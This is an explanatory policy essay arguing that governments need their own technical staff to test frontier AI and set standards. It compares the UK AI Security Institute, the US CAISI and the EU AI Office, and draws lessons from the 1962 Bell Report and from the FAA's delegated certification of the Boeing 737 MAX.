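# Why governments need their own technical capability to oversee frontier AI, and what relying on outside expertise costs

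## Technical capability in government: the terms and the main bodies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models, which in the summer of 2026 included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Every few months, one of these companies says that a new model is safe to release, and a government minister has to decide whether to believe it. Ministers cannot check such claims personally, so a government that wants to oversee frontier AI must decide whether the people who check them work for the state, the developer, or a firm paid by either.

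On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on the expertise of the state's own staff when he spoke to a committee of MPs. He told them that staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body that tests frontier models, thought AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He added that the staff were not certain of this (Associated Press, 2026). His office published a letter to him from the institute the same day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

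### The terms

Definitions of frontier AI differ on borderline cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, also counts specialised models and agents, which developers build on top of models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The report sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better system. An official who understood the best models of 2025 may therefore not understand those of 2026.

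In-house capability means the staff, equipment and working knowledge inside government that let it do technical work itself and judge the work of others. For example, researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own tests on models before release. Outside expertise is technical work or judgement that a government obtains from contractors, auditors, consultants or the companies it oversees. Most governments will use some of both. AISI has more than £15 million to give in grants, much of it to research teams elsewhere.

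An intelligent customer is an organisation that knows enough to specify, supervise and judge work it buys from others. Suppose a department pays a contractor to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and the contractor reports that the model refused. An official who has run such tests will ask whether the safeguards were on. If they were, the contractor has tested the safeguards, and the department still does not know what the model could do for someone who got round them. The main US testing body, called CAISI until autumn 2026, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards so that it can test them thoroughly. A department that does not know to ask for this may pay for a test that does not answer its question.

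That contractor was carrying out an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used evaluations to compare the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In its tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Ministers can use this gap to estimate roughly how long a dangerous skill stays behind companies' safeguards before it appears in a model anyone can download.

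Evaluations need compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Testing takes far less compute than training, but a tester still has to run the model, often many times on the same task. AISI has priority access to the UK's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme, which the institute values at a combined total of more than £1.5 billion.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how to measure something, build it or show that it is safe. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency founded in 1901, with setting the country's standards for data encryption. An encryption standard sets out the scrambling procedure step by step, so that firms that have never dealt with each other can make products that read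 each other's messages. A standard for testing AI might fix how many attempts a model gets at a task before the tester records a failure, because two laboratories that allow different numbers of attempts can report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Building, testing and setting standards

"Technical capability" covers building systems, testing them and setting standards for them, and a state can have any of these abilities without the others. The US government, for example, does not make cars for sale, but its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes them into walls with dummies inside. The agency's researchers then analyse the results, publish them and prescribe national safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, compares this practice with the voluntary arrangements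 for AI models.

The comparison is useful, but testing AI models differs from testing cars in two ways. A car-safety agency can buy its test car from a dealer, whereas a government that wants to test an AI model before release needs the developer to provide it. Engineers also broadly agree on what a crash does to a body and how to measure it, while part of an AI tester's job is still to work out what to measure, which makes the work closer to research than to inspection.

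Building AI also covers a wide range of work. The annual report of the UK's former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) lists AI products that the department's own staff built, including Consult and Redbox, which other departments now use. These are tools for office work, and building them is far easier than building a frontier model. AISI has also built Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations, so a testing body may need software engineers even if its government never trains a model of its own. People who ask whether the state should "build AI" usually mean frontier models, which are by far the most expensive kind to build.

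Standards and tests are harder to separate in practice, because people need to have run many tests before they can write sensible standards for how others should run them. The British government funds both through AISI, whose latest funding is for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

### Why the knowledge sits in companies

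The companies have the models, most of the chips and most of the specialists. The models matter most to an overseer. A closed model is on its developer's servers, and the developer's staff know how they trained it, what they tried that failed, and what it did in internal tests. Government testers see what the company agrees to show them. AISI works by agreement with the developers, and a dispute over British access arose in 2026.

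Governments have fewer chips than the leading AI companies mostly because they have less money. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. AISI, the British state's main testing body, has a budget of £66 million a year, so by his figure the companies spend roughly £7,600 for every pound it receives. The ratio overstates the problem, since much of the companies' money goes on data centres to serve paying customers, which a testing body doesn't need. Still, a company that spends on this scale can run experiments that no government body could afford to repeat.

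Governments have hired some of these specialists, though finding and keeping them is difficult. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identified Paul Christiano in July 2026 as head of AI safety at the US body. He used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which means getting models to behave as their makers intend. Specialists' knowledge also goes out of date. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, estimated in the same Lords debate that three generations of frontier models pass in twelve months. If he is right, a specialist who spends two years away from the work misses about six generations.

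Even a new state laboratory may rely on AI companies' support from the start. In October 2026, the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is not to oversee those two companies, but the example gives a sense of how resources are divided between companies and government.

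### AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit that year. It says it exists because responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". The government later changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name, which Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee by letter better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In July 2026 a new government broke up AISI's parent department, DSIT, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI has no regulatory powers and cannot stop a model's release. It has more than 100 technical staff and, by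 DSIT's count, had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of the July 2026 annual report.

The £66 million a year is AISI's own figure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute got £240 million in the government's Spending Review of June 2025. The government's review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so the sum comes to £60 million to £80 million a year, which is consistent with AISI's figure.

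In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to AISI's funding. HM Treasury did not say how many years the sum covers, although the same announcement lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute "over the next three years" and another item at £10 million per year. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the Budget, repeats the £120 million, also without a period. Over three years the money would raise AISI's budget by £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent; in a single year it would nearly triple it. The £66 million is therefore still the safest annual figure to use. The Budget also put £40 million into a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

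The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Biden's executive order on AI created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*). The latest name is in line with a 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

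CAISI's tasks include evaluating American and foreign models for national security risks and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Testing is also voluntary, under agreements the center signs with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But no law requires the companies or the rest of the federal government to act on its findings, and as of July 2026 no statute set out its responsibilities. It has also changed leaders more than once in 2026. Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI employs dozens of people rather than hundreds.

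The Associated Press says that CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts more funding for CAISSI. To the $10 million that Congress appropriates, it adds half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISSI receives over two years, for a total of $15 million in 2026.

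Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. Transformer's ratio is therefore almost exact. The Associated Press doesn't explain how it calculated its one-eighth, which implies about $80 million for AISI; £240 million over four years would give that result. Neither ratio seems to include the new £120 million. $15 million is the better figure for what CAISI can spend in 2026, and $10 million for what it can count on once the loan runs out. A bill before Congress in July would have raised its funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of AISI's.

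Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office has legal powers. The European Commission set it up in January 2024 inside its directorate-general for digital policy, and the EU's AI Act, which became law the same year, gave it the job of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from a developer, request access to a model (including its source code), evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict it or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

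The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so Europe could in principle enforce its rules largely with outside expertise. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff in the office, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 100-odd technical staff. The office also has no separate budget figure to compare with the British and American ones, because it is part of a larger department and shares its funding.

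Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada also have AI safety institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links some of these bodies, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute published the network's account of what evaluators agree on and what they haven't settled. China has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation and in verifying that companies comply.

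## Establishing the need: why a state should build, test and set standards itself

The argument for in-house capability is older than frontier AI. It comes largely from people who studied weapons contracts, company laboratories and management consultants, and writers on AI policy have since adapted it. It has five premises:

1. Rules for AI need facts that companies hold and have reasons to shade.
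2. People understand outside technical knowledge only if they have practised similar work themselves.
3. A buyer that cannot do the work cannot judge it.
4. Once a crisis has started, a government has no time to hire.
5. Governments lose the skills they do not use, so their dependence on others grows.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and they support state testing far better than they support state-built models.

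### The premises and their evidence

Regulators need facts from companies to apply their rules, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the EU, the US and China with the technical tools that existed at the time. They found no method for verifying whether a company was training a large model. The Commission would therefore have to rely heavily on the developer's own count, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to keep that count low. It could do so without lying, for example by arguing that preliminary training runs do not belong in the total. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the count, but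 that person could just as well work for a private auditor, so the case for government staff has to rest on the other premises.

The best-known statement of the idea that understanding takes practice comes from business research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. They also cited studies in which firms that did their own research were better at using other people's.

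Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy this ability by hiring new people or paying consultants, because newcomers do not know the firm's needs and routines, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. One expert is also not enough, because colleagues need some background to understand the expert's reports. If the same is true of governments, a ministry with one excellent AI adviser may have less capability than it appears to.

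Cohen and Levinthal wrote about profit-seeking firms, so applying their theory to regulators is an extrapolation. They also made an exception for outside knowledge that is easy to take in, where a firm's own research adds little. Some knowledge about AI is like that. An official can read a benchmark score without ever having run a model, but needs practice to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a skill or that the tester prompted it badly.

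The claim about buyers comes from the American experience with research contracts. By 1962 the US government was spending over $10 billion a year on research and development, up from about $100 million in the late 1930s, and more than 80 per cent of the work took place outside government. President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the arrangement with the heads of the main agencies involved, including the Defense Department and NASA. Their staff sent questionnaires and interviewed people at 28 government and private sites. The review produced the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report.

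The Bell Report's main conclusion was that the government should continue to rely heavily on contractors, though people who cite it in favour of in-house work sometimes leave this out. The condition was that full-time officials decide what work to do, when, by whom and at what cost, and that the government have enough competence of its own to ensure that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". Bell and his colleagues thought the Defense Department had come dangerously close to letting contractors' employees do the jobs of senior officials. They also warned that a series of contracts, each of them sensible, could together erode the government's ability to manage its programmes.

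Bell and his colleagues accepted that officials who weren't scientists could make some decisions, provided they understood the technical issues and could get advice from inside government as well as outside. This is a little weaker than the claim that a buyer that cannot do the work cannot judge it. Government laboratories were to be a major source of the advice. They were well placed to test and evaluate equipment for their own agencies, and people who had worked in them could go on to manage contracts.

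Bell went further before a House subcommittee that July, arguing that a government cannot work out in advance which skills to keep because it learns this only during development. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) concludes from this that contracted and in-house work have to overlap. A government that wants to know what to buy therefore has to accept some duplication.

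The Bell Report rests on the judgement of experienced people, not on a comparison of agencies that had laboratories with agencies that had none. The agency heads who signed it also had an interest in one of its main recommendations, higher federal salaries. Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to approve them that session in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. However, a subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, studied the government's laboratories the same year and mostly agreed with the report.

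Rockets also differ from AI in who buys them. The American government was almost the only customer of some of the firms it supervised. Military sales made up 99.2 per cent of the business of the Martin Company, an aircraft maker, in 1958, so officials who wanted information from Martin could threaten to stop paying. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public. Officials who oversee them need to understand the work just as well, but have to get access to it through a law or an agreement.

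The premise about crises has the thinnest evidence. Suppose a minister learns that a newly released model can help amateurs break into hospital computers. Recruiting a team would take months, and Cohen and Levinthal cited research showing that new technical staff then take considerable time to fit in. But the government could also call a contractor, and the Bell Report offers some support for that option. It observed that non-profit organisations had sometimes put together a competent research team faster than government rules would have allowed, and that companies could mobilise large resources quickly. A government in a crisis will probably want outside help, but it needs a few people already in post who know whom to call, what to ask for and whether the answer makes sense. Cohen and Levinthal counted knowledge of who knows what, and who can help with which problem, as part of absorptive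 capacity.

In *The Big Con*, a book criticising the consulting industry, Mazzucato and Collington warn that unused skills disappear. *How Consultants Mangle Government*, a New Republic interview about the book, describes a loop. A government comes to believe that it is bad at its job, so it stops investing in its own skills and pays others to do the work. Those others then do the learning, and the government knows less when the next task comes along. Hennen (2023), reporting on a discussion with Mazzucato, compares the process to muscles shrinking without exercise.

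The muscle comparison isn't evidence, and the cause could run the other way. Governments may hire consultants because they already lack the skills, as the New Republic's interviewer pointed out. Cohen and Levinthal describe a more precise mechanism, which they call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. Catching up also becomes more expensive, because each advance builds on earlier ones that the firm missed. AI moves quickly enough for governments to face the same risk.

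American history suggests that a government's technical capability need not decline, but that decline is hard to prevent. According to the 1962 Bell Report, the government's laboratories were losing competence, partly because contractors were competing for the same scientists. Yet Acquisition Talk reports that a 1966 review, Project Hindsight, rated government laboratories as comparable to industry. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had signed the Bell Report, but the same account says that budget reforms under him moved money from in-house organisations to large programmes destined for contractors.

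In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* (2023), Mazzucato and Collington write that consultants should advise openly from the sidelines, and should not be paid regardless of how they perform or be put in charge.

### The argument applied to AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early and detailed version of this argument for AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments now want to oversee. They argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they did not measure it, although they routinely measured inflation and traffic. They also argued that convening experts whenever a problem arose was too slow and haphazard.

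Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI in two ways. Governments would test systems already on the market for bias, robustness and possible misuse. They would also follow research by counting publications, tracking scores on standard benchmarks and estimating how much computing power and money large projects used. Whittlestone and Clark cited a 2019 study by the US standards agency, NIST, as a model for testing systems on the market. NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others, and published some 1,200 pages of additional technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, since companies keep changing their systems after release.

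They favoured a mixture of in-house and outside work. Governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies would do part of the measuring under grants or contracts. They expected in-house work to fit policy better than contracted work, reduce dependence on third parties, and create a group of skilled officials who could also advise other departments. They also recognised that a government could set up a measurement body whose results never reached the people making decisions, so they suggested small pilot projects, each for an official with a specific question.

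Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should examine what was commercially available and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. AISI and its American counterpart now have more access than this proposal allowed for, since they test unreleased models.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would know increasingly more than governments, and politicians, caught by surprise, would pass hurried and badly informed laws. Companies would also fund their own measurement schemes, which would serve commercial interests. These predictions are plausible, but Whittlestone and Clark did not compare countries that monitored AI with countries that did not, and in 2021 there was hardly anything to compare.

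A laboratory like the one the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, proposed in 2023 would go further than monitoring, because its staff would do AI research themselves. That is closer to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by practice. But a state laboratory doesn't have to train frontier models, and could work only on tests and safeguards.

Reuel and her colleagues were more concerned with people and tools. They cited figures showing that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while over 65 per cent went to companies and more than 25 per cent stayed in universities. The figures come from a 2017 source, before any of the AI institutes existed, so they describe the starting point better than the present. They divided the work that needs experts into setting priorities, turning those into verifiable requirements, and enforcing the requirements. A regulator that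 understands how developers work is more likely to catch violations, and developers who expect to be caught are more likely to comply.

But hiring alone would not be enough, according to Reuel and colleagues, because some of the necessary methods did not exist. They cited a review of safety testing which found that nobody had yet devised evaluations for many kinds of risk. They asked researchers to help by taking government jobs, sitting on advisory panels or joining standards committees, and they also wanted more independent auditors. They argued that governments need more expertise from both inside and outside, but did not say that the state should do everything itself.

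### How far the premises reach

All five premises support testing by government staff. Running tests gives officials facts that don't come from the developer's account and the practice they need to judge a contractor's results. A team that tests regularly also keeps its skills in use and is available in a crisis. The state has to run enough tests to know what good work looks like, but it doesn't have to run most of them. Bell and his colleagues admitted that it was not always easy to decide what to keep and what to delegate.

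Testing alone may also be too narrow. Cohen and Levinthal warned that organisations which learn by doing get better at what they already do, but gain little of the varied knowledge they need to understand something new. A team that ran the same cyberattack tests on every model would become very efficient at them but might still miss an unfamiliar danger. This is a good reason to let testers do their own research, even when it doesn't feed into the next evaluation.

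For standards, the strongest premise is that companies have reasons to slant the facts, because standards bodies rely mostly on experts from the industry concerned. Reuel and colleagues thought this fairly harmless when everyone wants the same thing, such as electronic devices that work together, but risky when the standard determines what the law requires of the people writing it. Whittlestone and Clark similarly worried that, without active government involvement, companies might end up assessing their own work under EU rules. The premise about practice also applies, since sensible standards depend on experience of testing. The premises about crises and fading skills matter much less, because committees work slowly and can usually wait for a new recruit. Together, the premises support putting knowledgeable officials on the committees, but they don't show that officials should write the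 standards alone. Reuel and colleagues also wanted academics and civil society groups to take part.

The argument is weaker for building models. A government that trained its own frontier model would learn a great deal about training, but it still wouldn't know what a company had done to a different model. The concern about losing skills also doesn't apply to a state that has never trained a frontier model. The premise about practice does support building, however. Cohen and Levinthal noted that firms with direct experience of manufacturing were better at recognising useful new information about their products. By the same logic, an official who has trained a model will probably find it easier to tell when a developer's account of its training leaves something out.

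Even so, this official could have trained a small model. NASA's Apollo moon programme is a useful comparison. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, NASA's engineers planned the programme and supervised contractors but, with a few important exceptions, did not build the flight hardware themselves. They needed to be as professionally competent as the people doing the work. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* describes how the centre responsible for the Saturn rocket kept its own strong laboratories and workshops, following what its director, Wernher von Braun, called a "dirty hands" philosophy. The equivalent in AI would be a team that trains small models, modifies open-weight ones and builds its own testing software, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Anyone who wants the state to build a frontier model needs a further reason, such as avoiding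 dependence on a foreign supplier, and that reason has little to do with oversight.

### Objections of principle

Perhaps the state doesn't need to know what models can do, so long as someone else has good reasons to find out. If the law made developers pay for the harm their models cause, they would look for dangers themselves. If it required them to publish their test results, outsiders could check those results, and licensed auditors could do the remaining work for a fee. These methods would draw on expertise that already exists outside the state, and would cost the taxpayer much less than a state laboratory.

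Reuel and colleagues answered part of this objection when they discussed a liability directive that the EU was then considering. Under the proposal, a developer could have been liable for foreseeable harm that probably resulted from neglecting its duty of care, and the authorities could have demanded its technical documents. Somebody would then have needed specialist knowledge to judge from those documents whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the developer had followed good practice. Checking published test results also takes specialist knowledge, and the paper describes the supply of organisations able to carry out audits as limited.

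This objection is only partly right. Courts can hear expert witnesses, university researchers can read published results, and auditors may become less scarce as demand grows. But a government would still have to decide whom to license and notice when an auditor's work was poor, which is the problem Bell and his colleagues described. Liability also does little to deter a harm too large for the company to pay for. The objection is a good reason for a government to employ fewer specialists than it otherwise would, but employing none would be risky.

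An overseer does not have to lead the field, any more than a tax inspector has to be better at business than the firms whose accounts he reads. Government testers will lag behind the companies in many respects, since companies know about their models first and can spend far more. Other critics say that government will always lag, so the money buys knowledge that is already out of date. But Whittlestone and Clark added that some progress in AI is predictable, because researchers have found regular relationships between the computing power that goes into a model and how well it performs, so someone who tracks computing power can get some warning of what is coming.

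Lockout is sometimes a reason for governments to invest early, but Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm that had fallen behind might be rational to stay out, because catching up would cost more than it was worth. Unlike a firm that leaves a market, a government remains responsible for public safety whether or not it understands the technology. For a government, the expense of catching up is therefore mainly a reason not to fall further behind.

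A more troubling objection is that the state may use its experts for something other than oversight. Staff who can test whether a model is good at hacking can also tell an intelligence agency how to use it, and they may have to keep their findings secret. The Bell Report, one source of the argument for state expertise, was largely about weapons, since the Defense Department accounted for $7.1 billion of the $12.4 billion that the US government expected to spend on research and development in the 1963 fiscal year. Whittlestone and Clark, who also argue for state expertise, suggested that monitoring security-related AI research might give a government "a strategic edge". If several governments reason this way, each may treat the others' testing bodies as part of an arms race.

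Nobody has shown that a government can guarantee the experts it hires for oversight will never work on military AI, and this is a real drawback of employing them. However, a state that wants military AI can buy it from companies, so refusing to hire civilian testers would not prevent military use and would leave fewer people able to question it. Governments can also publish results, as NIST did with facial recognition. These arguments work reasonably well for testing and standards, where much of the value comes from others seeing the findings, but badly for building, because a state that owned a powerful model could put it to military use without asking anyone outside.

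Finally, medicines regulators don't make medicines, and few people think they should. This is a strong argument against requiring an overseer of AI to build frontier models. It may even count against state testing, since medicines regulators mostly judge trials that the manufacturers run and pay for, and their staff are experts in assessing that evidence.

The comparison depends on two things that medicines regulators have. The first is settled methods. Researchers broadly agree on how to run a clinical trial, so a regulator can tell the manufacturer what to do and check whether it did it. The second is the power to keep a drug off the market until the evidence is good enough, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to supply that evidence. A government with both could leave most AI testing to developers and employ a smaller staff to judge the results. As of December 2026, the British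 and American testing bodies have neither settled methods for testing AI nor the power to keep a model off the market.

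## Counting the cost of relying on outside expertise

Aviation is a good test of the objection about medicines regulators, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has both things the AI testing bodies lack. It works from detailed safety standards, and nobody can sell a new airliner in the US until it certifies the design. For more than fifty years it has also let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. This is delegated oversight, in which a company, or someone the company pays, checks compliance on the regulator's behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019 two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

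### Boeing 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA came to approve the aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and committee Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its figures on delegation come mostly from the Transportation Department's inspector general and an expert review that the FAA commissioned.

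The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. That sensor gave false readings on both flights. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, until the pilots could not recover.

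The people who understood MCAS worked for Boeing, and so did most of the people who checked the aircraft for the government. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", employees who judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the rules. The FAA office that supervised them had 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 representatives, and only six of those engineers were senior. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk designs, but the work it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS.

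Some of the representatives knew things that might have changed the FAA's mind. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. These concerns closely matched what happened on both flights more than two years later, but the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

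The structure of the programme made this silence more likely. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the programme it created in 2005, Boeing appointed them, and Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The FAA understandably wanted fewer enquiries because its office had so few engineers, but it also lost its most direct source of bad news. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

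The FAA also made decisions without knowing relevant facts. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed to move the aircraft's stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. Someone who had followed the testing of MCAS would probably have asked what had changed.

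The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, drawing on the expert review, thought the FAA's own engineers would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known the details. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. There is also evidence that noticing would not have been enough, because more engineers don't help much if their managers ignore them. FAA specialists objected to the routing of a rudder cable on the MAX and to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, but their own managers sided with Boeing and overruled them. The committee's staff called this regulatory capture, meaning that the overseer had come to serve the interests of the company it oversaw.

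### How much of the harm came from delegation

At least four things went wrong at the FAA besides delegation. The rules were weak. The committee acknowledged that Boeing did not have to share the simulator result and that the representatives did not always break a rule by staying silent. The office was also short of people. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to supervise delegated work, and that its inspectors often recorded paperwork errors while missing more serious risks. According to Airfreight.news, a later review by the inspector general again found too little expertise and too few staff. Managers also overruled their specialists. Finally, FAA offices communicated badly with each other, so some officials making decisions about the MAX lacked information that the agency already had.

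Delegation itself contributed by putting the people who knew about the danger under the authority of a company with reasons to play it down. A stricter duty to report or a larger office would have helped with this. But simply ending delegation in 2013 would not have helped, because 24 engineers could not have done the work of 1,500 people. They would have certified the aircraft years late or checked very little of it.

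Most of the financial cost fell on Boeing. Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever* counts $20.7 billion in costs that Boeing disclosed, including $8.6 billion in compensation to customers with grounded aircraft. The grounding lasted more than 20 months. Boeing also agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, according to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines and may overlap with the $20.7 billion. Fortune's *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department* (2025) reports a further deal that year, which included $445 million for victims' families.

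Another hundred engineers, at a total cost of $250,000 each per year, would have cost the FAA $25 million a year, so $20.7 billion would have paid for them for about 800 years. This doesn't prove that hiring them would have been worthwhile, because they might have missed the fault or been overruled. Governments hire too few engineers perhaps because the salaries come out of the agency's budget every year, while the losses from a crash fall on passengers, airlines and the manufacturer.

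### The evidence in favour of delegation

The safety record under delegation is very good. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate checks to manufacturers, because the manufacturers' engineers know the product best. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, argues that the FAA could not reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. The post compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. It gives no source for these figures, but the argument holds even if they are fairly inaccurate.

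However, the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Airliners fly for decades, so many of those in service between 2010 and 2018 were certified under the older arrangements. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent crashes. And the figure covers only US airlines, so it would not have counted the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

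A later comparison by the FAA provides better evidence. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. FAA staff issued them instead until September 2025, when the agency and Boeing began alternating weeks. Over eight months the two found comparable production quality, according to the FAA (2026), and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained authority to issue all the certificates for both models.

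This comparison supports delegation, since it sets company staff against government staff on the same task. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful in its own weeks. Checking that a finished aircraft matches an approved design is also easier than deciding whether the design is safe, and MCAS was a fault in the design. The FAA could make the comparison only because it still had inspectors who could do the work themselves. An earlier attempt to return the job to Boeing, in 2023, was based on much less evidence. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria and had relied on three inspections for the 787.

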